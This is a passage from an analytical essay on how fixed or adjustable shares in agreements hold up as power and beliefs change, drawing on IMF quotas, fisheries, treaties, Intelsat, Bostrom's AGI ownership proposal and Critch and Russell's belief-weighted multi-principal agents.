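The IMF's Board of Governors approved a substantial change to quota shares in December 2010, as the research institute IISD records. The reform moved more than 6 per cent of shares to emerging economies and other under-represented countries, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, according to the IMF's *Quota Reform* (2016). It took effect the next month, and China became the third-largest shareholder.

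During the delay, China and other large emerging economies founded two lenders of their own, the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Boston University's *Who Controls Multilateral Development Finance?* cites scholars who attribute this partly to those countries' lack of a voice in existing banks. The five founders of the New Development Bank gave themselves equal votes. China took about a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, enough to block its most important decisions, much as the United States can at the IMF.

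These banks are weaker evidence against the IMF's quotas than they may seem. They finance roads and power stations and compete more with the World Bank, where voting power is similarly skewed. Governments have also founded a new development bank about every three years since 1945, and China had other reasons to want one, including influence and work for its construction companies. The same five countries created a closer rival to the IMF, a $100 billion emergency pool. But all five are still IMF members, and each can draw most of its allotment from the pool only if it also has an IMF programme.

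In December 2023, IMF members raised all quotas by 50 per cent without changing anyone's share of the votes. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* notes that the decision was not unanimous, because many countries had demanded a realignment. Keeping the old shares made an agreement about money possible, since no country had to lose voting share, but it disappointed the countries that wanted more votes. The governors asked for realignment proposals by June 2025.

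Even the simple increase has stalled. The IMF gave members until 15 November 2024 to consent, but in October 2026 the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The journalist David Lawder reports that the increase would need no budget outlay, because most of the American money would come from another IMF lending facility. The Treasury also insists on a new formula before any realignment.

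IMF members have so far agreed only on principles. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026), from April 2026, calls for shares that better reflect countries' economic positions but without "excessive change" for any country in a single review. It also records disagreement among members over whether the 2008 formula still meets their own criteria. That month the committee of ministers that guides the IMF failed to issue a joint statement for the eighth time, according to *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform. In September 2026 finance ministers of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, again demanded changes, according to *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

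### Lebanon and Cyprus

Arrangements to share power between communities in Lebanon and Cyprus ended in violence, though fixed shares were only one of several causes. In 1943 Lebanon's leaders agreed on a Christian president, a Sunni Muslim prime minister and six Christian members of parliament for every five Muslims. They relied on a 1932 census that had found a narrow Christian majority. Muslims probably became the majority later, but the country never held another census. Civil war began in 1975. Many Muslims resented the old ratio, but the country also had deep poverty and armed Palestinian groups, and Syria and Israel both intervened. The 1989 peace agreement divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. In Cyprus the shares never matched the population. The 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18 per cent of the people, 30 per cent of the seats in parliament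 and a vice-president with a veto. In November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the veto and much else, and fighting broke out within weeks. But many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both sides had armed groups with support from abroad, so a constitution with more proportionate shares might also have failed.

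### How shares lose acceptance

Short of violence, parties who no longer accept a division may break the rules, work around them, leave, or stay and campaign for a change that others block. What they do depends partly on who physically controls the resource.

*Non-compliance* is easiest when thousands of people handle the resource out of sight. In the early 2000s, Scottish skippers landed mackerel and herring worth tens of millions of pounds without declaring them. Undeclared fish are profitable however fair the quota, so this is poor evidence that the skippers rejected Britain's percentage shares. But a government that thinks its share is unfair has less reason to spend money on policing its own fishermen.

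*Bypass* leaves the official shares unchanged but makes them matter less. Quota-hopping did this to British fishing rights. Something similar happened at the IMF after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when several governments in the region built up large dollar reserves, partly so that they would never have to borrow from the fund again. A country that doesn't expect to need the IMF loses less by having few votes there. Bypass can therefore reduce the pressure for reform while the institution becomes less important, a decline that is not visible in the official shares.

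A party can leave an agreement only if it has an alternative. Britain had its own waters, and China had enough money to found a bank. Arizona can't replace the Colorado River, so the losing side in disputes over the river turns to judges and federal officials. These cases fit the outside option principle fairly well. British fishermen complained for decades without changing the percentages, which moved only when their country left the EU. But the IMF's main reform doesn't fit as well. Members agreed on it in 2010, before either rival bank existed, so at most the banks helped persuade Congress to approve it.

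*Blocked reform* can be mistaken for acceptance, since the shares stay the same in both cases. Most governments say the IMF's quotas need to change, but the quotas survive because the countries that would lose most from reform have enough votes to block it. As Beetham pointed out about the British electoral system, an arrangement may lose its justification long before anyone manages to replace it.

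Whether shares were percentages or volumes mattered as much as how long they lasted. European ministers could cut a catch limit by half without renegotiating how it was divided, because percentages still add up to 100 when there are fewer fish. The Colorado's shares were volumes, so they did not shrink with the river's flow. But percentages did not help a fleet when fish moved into a sea where it had a small quota. They protect an agreement against changes in the total, but not against changes in what each party needs or can do.

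### Agreements that attract no attention

These cases probably make fixed shares look worse than they are, because people write more about agreements that cause trouble. Suppose 100 agreements fix shares and 20 break down. If historians study 16 of the failures and only 4 of the successes, their readers will think four in five fail, when only one in five does.

In 1907 two oil companies, Royal Dutch and Shell, combined their businesses and divided the income 60:40, the same split as in A and B's reservoir. They kept to it for 98 years, through two world wars, and used the same ratio when they merged into a single company in 2005. The arrangement may have lasted partly because both companies had put all their operations into the joint business, so neither could grow stronger than the other. If so, it is good evidence that fixed shares can last for a very long time, but not that they can survive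 a large shift in power.

The cases are also biased in the opposite direction, toward shares that lasted. Most divisions that collapsed within a year or two are forgotten, and the three main cases had all lasted for decades before anyone could study how they aged. Statistics on large numbers of treaties would better show how often shares fail.

The cases also cannot show how much of the damage came from drift. The Colorado's shares were too large from the beginning, and the climate then made the error worse, so the river would be in trouble even if no state had gained power over another. Britain might have left the European Union even if its fishing quota had been fair. None of these disputes came close to the point where one side would gain by fighting, so they cannot show whether fixed shares prevent wars between rivals. They also don't show how well a rule for adjusting shares would have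 done, such as the one that tied members' shares in the satellite organisation Intelsat to their use of the system.

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic offer a rough comparison with open shares. In the late 2000s large numbers of the fish began to appear around Iceland, which had caught hardly any before. Iceland set itself a large quota, and the Faroe Islands raised theirs. The European Union, Norway and the Faroes agreed on shares in 2014 without Iceland, but their agreement lapsed after 2020. For most of this period the countries' quotas added up to more than scientists advised, and for 2026 the scientists called for a cut of more than two thirds. Relative stability looks better by comparison, but the mackerel had moved, and a fixed division is hardest to keep when fish move. If the coastal states had fixed their shares in 1983, Iceland would have had almost none of the fish and a strong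 reason to ignore the agreement.

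## Rules for changing shares without open bargaining

Fixed shares would have left Iceland with almost no mackerel, and open bargaining led to overfishing. The coastal states might have done better with a rule, agreed in advance, that changed the shares as the fish moved. A and B could adopt such a rule for their reservoir. It could be a formula, a band that permits limited adjustments, a date for new talks, a right to sell shares, or an amendment procedure that is hard but possible to use.

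### Formulas

Suppose A and B divide the water in proportion to their populations, which they count every ten years. A has 600,000 people and B has 400,000, so the shares start at 60:40. If A grows to 900,000 and B to 500,000, the next count moves the shares to about 64:36 without any negotiation.

But if B's population and A's army both grow, the rule moves more water to B just as A becomes more able to take it. The new shares may be fairer than the old ones but easier for A to overturn.

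The states also have to choose the measure. Suppose A has half the people but produces 70 per cent of the two states' combined output. A formula that puts a weight of w on output and the rest on population gives A

50 + 20w

units. Equal weights give A 60. If A gets the weight on output raised to three quarters, it gains 5 units a year, as much as it might win in an open negotiation. On the day they sign, a formula can simply be a chosen division in disguise, as the IMF's first one was. It makes a difference only when its inputs change, and the states may not know which of them those changes will favour.

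Once the formula is in force, each state has a reason to inflate its inputs. If A reports 50,000 people who don't exist, its share rises from 60 to almost 62. An outside counter could prevent this, but a state that expects to lose may try to stop the count. If the shares depend on past use, a state that saves water this year gets less next year, so both states will water fields that don't need it.

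Rewarding contributions can also lead to waste, even though contributions are useful. Suppose each state's share equals its part of the total spending on the dam. This is Tullock's contest again, with maintenance in place of lawyers. With 100 units to win, each of the two states spends 25. If the dam needs only 16 units' worth of maintenance a year, 34 of the 50 units they spend are wasted. The states could instead fix the shares of 68 units and divide the other 32 in proportion to contributions. Each would then spend 8, for the total of 16 that the dam needs, but they would have to know how much maintenance it needs before they wrote the rule.

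### Bands

A *band* keeps the shares constant while some measure stays between two limits, and adjusts them only when the measure passes a limit. The least-change rule works this way, but its limits depend on when each party would rather leave, which nobody can observe directly, so A and B would need a substitute they can measure. They might keep 60:40 while A has between 50 and 70 per cent of their combined population, and move the shares by one unit for every percentage point beyond that range.

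If A claims 62 per cent of the population and B's statisticians say 58, the shares are the same either way, so neither state has much reason to argue or cheat. The incentive returns near the edge of the range where shares stay fixed, and it grows with the size of the adjustment. If A got ten more units as soon as it passed 70 per cent, it could gain all ten by inventing a few thousand people. Under the one-for-one rule, an extra percentage point would gain it only one unit.

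A and B must also decide what happens if the population changes back. Suppose A reaches 73 per cent, gets 63 units and then falls to 65 per cent. A keeps the extra 3 units if the limits moved with its share, but loses them if the limits stayed where they were. If A keeps growing, either version becomes an ordinary formula, because every new count changes the shares.

The states might limit adjustments to 5 units a decade, so that B's farmers have time to adapt. This works if power shifts slowly. But if A's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.60 to 0.80, A will fight unless it gets at least 70 units, and the rule gives it only 65.

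### Reviews and expiry dates

A and B could also agree on when to talk again and leave the new division open. Many treaties work this way. In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos (2016) reports on a random sample of treaties from the United Nations' register. The typical treaty in the sample has an end date, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. This is surprising if states make promises believable mainly by restricting their own future choices.

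Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why states might set an end date for an agreement. Two states know that an agreement will benefit them, but they can learn how it will divide the benefits only by trying it. They can sign it permanently, or sign it for a limited time and then correct the division.

Suppose states A and B build a second dam and want to share its benefits equally, but nobody knows how it will affect each side's groundwater. The benefits are equally likely to be split 70:30 or 30:70. If the value of a share is its square root, this gamble is worth about 48 certain units a year to each state, 2 fewer than an equal split. They could sign for ten years, see how the dam works and then correct the division to 50:50. Over the next thirty years, the correction would be worth about 60 units to each state, without discounting. A second round of talks is therefore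 worthwhile unless the talks themselves would use up more than that gain.

Random variation, which Koremenos calls noise, weakens the case for renegotiating. If rainfall varies so much that ten years of measurements can't show which state is gaining, the states will go to the trouble of new talks without having learned anything.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on a random sample of treaties about economics, the environment, human rights and security. A 2009 working paper by Koremenos describes the sample as 145 agreements, 71 of them economic. One group of researchers judged what problems the states had faced and another recorded what the treaties contained, so neither could fit its answers to the other's. States set end dates more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when new talks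 would be more burdensome. These results are good evidence that states choose end dates for sensible reasons, but weaker evidence that the end dates made the treaties work better.

In the 2001 model, the second round of talks corrects for what the states have learned but not for any change in their power. Haftel and Thompson (2018) likewise argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments renegotiate investment treaties when they learn more about the treaties' consequences. But B mainly fears a review at which A asks for more only because it has grown stronger.

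Koremenos examined that problem in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), using coffee as an example. In 1962 exporting countries agreed on quotas to keep the price up, and their quotas also set their votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries were quickly expanding production and wanted shares that could change. As Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the countries settled the dispute by agreeing on an end date, because all of them were willing to keep to the quotas for a limited time. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

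The largest exporter thus gave up a fifth of its share without destroying the agreement, but the quotas ended in 1989. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, attribute the failure to members' conflicting objectives and to the countries that never joined. New talks could move shares among members but couldn't stop outsiders from selling coffee.

End dates also seem to make the first negotiation easier. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's argument about holding out. But states may leave end dates out of their most important treaties, which would take longer to negotiate anyway.

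An agreement with an end date discourages investment as that date approaches. If a canal takes fifteen years to pay for itself, B will stop building canals fifteen years before the agreement expires, unless the states have agreed to compensate whoever built them.

An end date can give members a chance to make an arrangement permanent, as it did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed that it last indefinitely. According to Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies objected. An Italian delegate warned that an "iron corset" on future generations might burst, and Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the members would decide whether to extend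 the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

By 1995 the European allies no longer objected, partly because the United States had given them military help. The main opposition came from developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers hadn't disarmed. An end date may therefore give leverage to parties other than those who asked for it. According to the Acronym Institute, the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote the first time they reached the end date.

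The members still hold review conferences. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, but the German research institute SWP (2026) judges that the treaty remains resilient. If members fail to agree at a review, the existing treaty stays in place.

A and B would have to decide whether 60:40 stays in force if their own review fails, since that affects how hard each can bargain. They could also agree that each state will draw 5 fewer units until they settle, so that both lose by stalling. But the state that can better withstand the loss would have the advantage.

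### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, combined a formula, limits on the formula's results and a promise of new talks. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history as a possible precedent for a joint AI project.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim satellite agreement. Members put up capital, paid for the service and earned a return on their investment. Their votes depended on how much they expected to use the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, an input the United States had found before anyone signed and which raised its share because of places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

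It began with a little over 60 per cent of the votes. As new countries joined, the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17 per cent.

| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Definitive terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | At least 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
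| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, under a set procedure |

Even with a majority, the United States couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent together, so the United States needed at least one European country. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently if the other four countries agreed. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

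Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans accepted the interim terms because the agreement required new talks, in which they would be stronger. The Americans accepted new talks because they wanted a system quickly and cared most about the early decisions, especially what kind of satellite to build. They tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Strictly fixed shares would have ruled out this deal.

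The interim agreement took about two years to set up. Talks to replace it began in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then. Under the new agreement, the American share could fall as other countries used the satellites more, and by the 1980s it was roughly a quarter.

Intelsat is the best example here of shares that adjusted to a large change without a breakdown. But the United States also had less and less to lose. Its military had separate satellites, and Intelsat faced competition from regional systems in the 1980s and from fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The Cold War, which had given the Americans much of their reason for sharing the system, had also ended. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

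### Shares that can be sold

Owners of a private company don't need a formula or a conference to change their shares, because they can sell them. A and B could likewise sell permanent rights to water. If ten of B's units are worth $3 million to A and $2 million to B, both gain from a sale at any price in between. The shares move to 70:30 only if B agrees, and A has to show how much it wants the water by paying for it.

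Selling water preserves most of the protection that fixed shares give B, provided that A wouldn't do better by taking the water by force. Once A is strong enough to gain by fighting, it has little reason to pay for water that B would have to concede anyway. Sales also favor whoever can pay, so they can't help B if its population doubles while it stays poor. And a government may sell water that its successors will need.

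Selling votes is more dangerous than selling water. Suppose nine provinces have one vote each and equal shares of a 100-unit reservoir, about 11 units apiece. Any five votes can decide where all the water goes. A province that expects a buyer to get five votes from the others will sell its own for almost nothing, because it expects to lose its water anyway. If every province reasons this way, a buyer could take control of all 100 units for the price of a few units.

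Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) contains some possible safeguards. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Bostrom suggests that one or more companies should develop it, that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them, and that the host country should regulate them. In one version, no country could own more than a high limit, such as 20 per cent.

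Shares could also carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns a part of the profits, but shares in classes A, B and C carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to important founders. If the company issued a million class A shares, 100,000 in class B and 10,000 in class C, the class C owners would get less than 1 per cent of the profits but have 83 per cent of the votes. Investors could then trade the rights to most of the profits with little effect on who controls the company.

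Bostrom mainly argues that property rights may hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose, because they already have strong laws and habits behind them. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Rivals can buy part of the project instead of racing against it. The company could also put data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the company's host government broke its promises.

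Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but compares this with the alternatives. Global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. The comparison is fair for profits, but shares with unequal voting rights could make control much more concentrated than ownership.

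The host government is probably the greatest danger. It can promise not to nationalise the company, but the company's value could rise enormously as its AI improved, while the diplomatic and legal penalties for seizing it might stay much the same. The protections would therefore have to grow with the company's value.

### Hard but possible amendment

An agreement can also omit automatic changes and specify only how many parties must consent to a new division. Constitutions provide the most evidence on how long such arrangements last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the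 term Jefferson proposed.

They find that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. They explain this by considering a leader who wants to exceed the constitution's limits, often during a war or another crisis. The leader can obey, seek an amendment or a helpful court ruling, or discard the constitution. If others are likely to enforce the limits and an amendment is achievable, the leader has less reason to discard it. Similarly, A might campaign for a difficult vote on its share instead of abandoning the treaty.

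Norway is Ginsburg and Melton's favourite example. The Local, a news site, describes a paper in which they credit the long life of the country's 1814 constitution to how easily Norwegians can change it. At the time, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. But Norway's parliament can't vote on a proposed amendment until after the next general election, so a temporary majority has to persuade the voters first.

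Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, summarises the book's view that a constitution so flexible that anyone can easily change it no longer sets stable limits. Involving many groups in writing and approving a constitution also helps it last, as does writing it in detail. Detail shows that the parties settled their disputes instead of hiding them behind vague words, which is a reason to write down an exact number of units.

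Most constitutional amendments evidently change little. When Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features, amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions, while new ones had a correlation of only 0.53 with those they replaced. This weakens the objection that flexible constitutions survive by definition, because a country that rewrites everything through amendments, as South Korea has roughly done several times, still has the same constitution. A more serious difficulty for A and B is that a constitution can survive by giving up its original shares, so even if their treaty lasts, the 60:40 split may not.

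The parties also have to decide how many votes an amendment needs, and they may later disagree about that number. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule *self-stable* if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. Suppose the nine provinces decide everything by five votes, but six would prefer a threshold of seven. Those six can vote to change the threshold to seven, so the rule of five is not self-stable. After the change, the other three provinces can't lower it again.

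Barberà and Jackson also study constitutions with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that threshold. If the provinces need five votes for ordinary decisions but seven to change the rules, the six that dislike the rule of five can't raise the threshold, even though they are two thirds of the provinces. Self-stability is therefore very easy to satisfy. Even a unanimity rule is self-stable whenever a single province prefers it to every alternative.

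### What has to stay fixed

All five designs let shares change, but each depends on terms that the parties must not reopen.

| Design | What A and B still have to fix | How a party could try to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The measure, its weights and who does the counting | Propose a "better" measure |
| Band | The limits, the size of each step and whether the limits move | Ask for an exception near the edge |
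| Review | The date and what happens if talks fail | Demand early talks, or stall |
| Sale | The first owners, the votes attached to shares and any limit on ownership | Seize shares, or buy through a friendly third party |
| Amendment | The number of votes needed, including to change that number | Change the threshold first |

Negotiating the rule initially may be no easier than negotiating fixed shares, since a party that wins a favourable rule benefits for as long as the rule lasts. A and B might agree on a census rule if both populations are growing at the same rate, but probably not if B already expects to lose ten units at the next count.

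A rule also has more parts than a number, which makes breaches harder to see. Under a census rule, A could take 66 units and justify this by claiming that the count should include seasonal workers. B would then have to win an argument about who lives in A before its allies could agree that A had broken the treaty.

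## Fixed weights when principals predict different things

Population counts, reviews and sales let shares change when something about the parties changes. Another argument against fixed weights would apply even if A and B stayed equally strong, populous and productive forever, because it depends only on their making different predictions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument for putting fixed weights in an agent's objective is Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two principals assign the same probabilities to everything their agent might encounter, and the agent follows a *policy*, a complete plan for what to do in every situation. According to the theorem, a policy can be Pareto optimal only if it maximises the expected value of w1·U1 + w2·U2 for some pair of weights that stay the same whatever the agent observes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives the version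 for a whole society. If the individuals and a planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects every unanimous preference, the planner must add up the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the principals still have to bargain over them.

The argument can be drawn on a graph where each policy is a point and each axis measures one principal's expected utility. By tossing a biased coin to choose between two policies, the agent can reach any point on the line between them, so the points form a shape with no dents. Through any Pareto-optimal point, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

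Critch and Russell show that this still works when the principals' beliefs differ, as long as each principal's axis uses that principal's own beliefs. But the weights apply to what the principals expect before the agent has observed anything. An agent that keeps using the same weights after each observation can miss a policy that both principals would have preferred.

### Betting on the cake

Suppose the cake-cutting robot described earlier belongs to Alice and Bob. Each still values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, but the cake may now turn out to be red or green. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green.

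If the robot always cuts the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, but a robot with fixed weights can't follow it. Whatever the colour, such a robot cuts the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has the larger weight. At exactly one third or two thirds the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, but even then one of the principals can expect no more than 20.

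To find the right weights, start with 0.5 for each principal and write out the value of a plan before anyone has seen the cake:

0.5 × [0.9·A(red) + 0.1·A(green)] + 0.5 × [0.1·B(red) + 0.9·B(green)].

Here A(red) is the value to Alice of whatever the robot does with a red cake, and the other terms are defined in the same way. What the robot does with a red cake affects only 0.45·A(red) and 0.05·B(red). So if the cake is red, the best plan gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

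| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score if Alice gets it all | Score if the robot cuts it | Score if Bob gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot sees the cake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| The cake is red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| The cake is green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

Critch first proved that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal gave to what the agent has since observed. The agent must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that principal. Critch and Russell restated this general result. If the principals have the same beliefs, the agent multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

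This is the same multiplication as in Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to update the probability of a hypothesis, but here it changes whose wishes the agent serves. Critch and Russell compare this to settling a bet. But the agent doesn't bet on every disagreement. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, seeing red would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut the cake. Both would want this because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

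Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. *Diverse Beliefs* (Brown and Rogers, 2010) models investors who interpret the same information differently. If the investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, each investor's share of total wealth shifts in proportion to the probability they assigned to what happened.

### Small disagreements over many years

The cake example involves only one bet, but a long-lived agent can settle a new one with every observation. Suppose a machine runs the reservoir with starting weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A expects 30 per cent of years to be dry and B expects 20 per cent. Each dry year multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each wet year multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The table shows A's weight if exactly one year in five is dry. In the last column, A initially considers the 30 and 20 per cent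 figures equally likely.

| Years | A's weight if it is certain of 30 per cent | A's weight if it is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

A loses nearly all its influence because of a disagreement of ten percentage points, although its army and population haven't changed. An undecided A loses much less, since it gives every sequence of wet and dry years at least half the probability that B does, and the ratio of A's weight to B's can therefore never fall below half its starting value. The rule takes the most weight from principals who are confident and wrong.

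Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid representing a frozen lake, and each principal wants it to reach a different goal. The first principal believes every move succeeds, while the second believes the agent slips 20 per cent of the time.

When moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second principal's goal but turned towards the first principal's goal after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the second principal's relative weight by 0.8, leaving it at about a sixth of its original value. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

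The theorem predicts both results, and the test used only one simple grid. The test shows how the rule works in practice, but not whether people would accept it.

### When the loser wants out

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing. He agreed to the policy because he expected 27, but he would now much rather have half the cake, so the time-inconsistency problem arises again.

If Bob could always get half the cake after losing, and Alice could not, Alice would expect only 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 from the bet, so she would refuse it. If both could reopen the deal, the robot would cut every cake. Critch and Russell accept that their approach helps only if the principals will uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Fixed equal weights are easier to sustain because neither principal has a new complaint once the colour is known.

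Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each step by running 100 simulations from each position, using that principal's own beliefs. When moves always succeeded, the second principal remained hopeful until the agent turned away from its goal, when its expectations fell sharply. On the slippery lake, the first principal lost hope after one move. A principal might therefore want to leave very early in an agent's life. If it were powerful enough to do so, the weights would have to depend on its power as well as its predictions.

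In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that the result doesn't establish how people ought to share an agent, and that following it could lead to many bad outcomes. He sees a conflict between fairness and cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect 22 from buying a separate robot. They would refuse a shared robot that always cuts the cake, but accept one that bets. Critch mainly worries that countries might fight over AI systems or race to build them if they can't agree to share one. The bet makes sharing more attractive, but only by giving the two sides expectations that can't both be right.

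### Misstating beliefs

The robot also has to find out what Alice and Bob believe. The cake example shows that the rule can still tempt principals to misstate their beliefs, although one referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought it removed that temptation by rewarding a principal whose stated beliefs fit the evidence.

Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red but reports 50 per cent, while Bob reports his beliefs honestly. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 0.83, and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36, which is still above one third, so she gets half. By her own beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By his own beliefs, Bob expects 18, less than he would get if the robot simply cut the cake.

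| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50 per cent | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by reporting 50 per cent, whatever the other does. If both do so, the robot always cuts the cake and they lose everything they hoped to gain from the bet.

Brown and Rogers find much the same thing in a market where investors can misstate their beliefs. One investor can gain by doing this, but when all of them do it, they never all gain, and sometimes they all lose. In a related model, *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) finds that agents misreport their beliefs whenever real trade is possible, although the model limits how far their reports are from the truth.

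### What the principals know about each other

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principals' beliefs are *common knowledge* when they build the agent. Alice knows what Bob believes, Bob knows that she knows, and so on, so neither could misreport their beliefs without being detected. Critch and Russell also assume that each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees.

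That is a demanding assumption. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior beliefs can't continue to disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge, so Alice and Bob must have different priors. Critch told Filan that different priors are realistic, because people grow up in different cultures with different information, but he doubts that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people might argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress".

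The assumption matters because, when people have unequal information, the better-informed one can use a bet to exploit the other. If Bob has secretly looked at the cake, his eagerness to bet should make Alice suspicious. Critch suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the details to future work. The obvious first step for A and B is to exchange their rainfall records, which might remove some of their disagreement and so some of their reason to bet.

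*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that people's beliefs could become less accurate if automated planning spared them the need to settle their disagreements. The threat of losing weight in the agent's decisions would encourage accuracy, but only among principals who understood the bets they were making.

### Is the bet a real improvement?

Even if Alice and Bob report honestly and keep no secrets, the bet may not make them better off. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that a trade based on different tastes differs from one based on contradictory beliefs. Alice can like apples and Bob bananas without either being wrong, but if they bet on next year's oil price because they make opposite forecasts, at least one of them is mistaken.

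They propose that a change should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. A deal between an inventor and an investor can pass this test even if she is 90 per cent sure that her company will succeed and the investor puts the chance at 30 per cent. She needs somebody to share the risk, and both would still want the deal if they agreed on 90 per cent. The cake bet fails the test because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

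The bet is also wasteful under any shared belief, because a whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, while two halves are worth 40 in total. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) gives a similar example. Two economists bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural filling, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. To find out, they have to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

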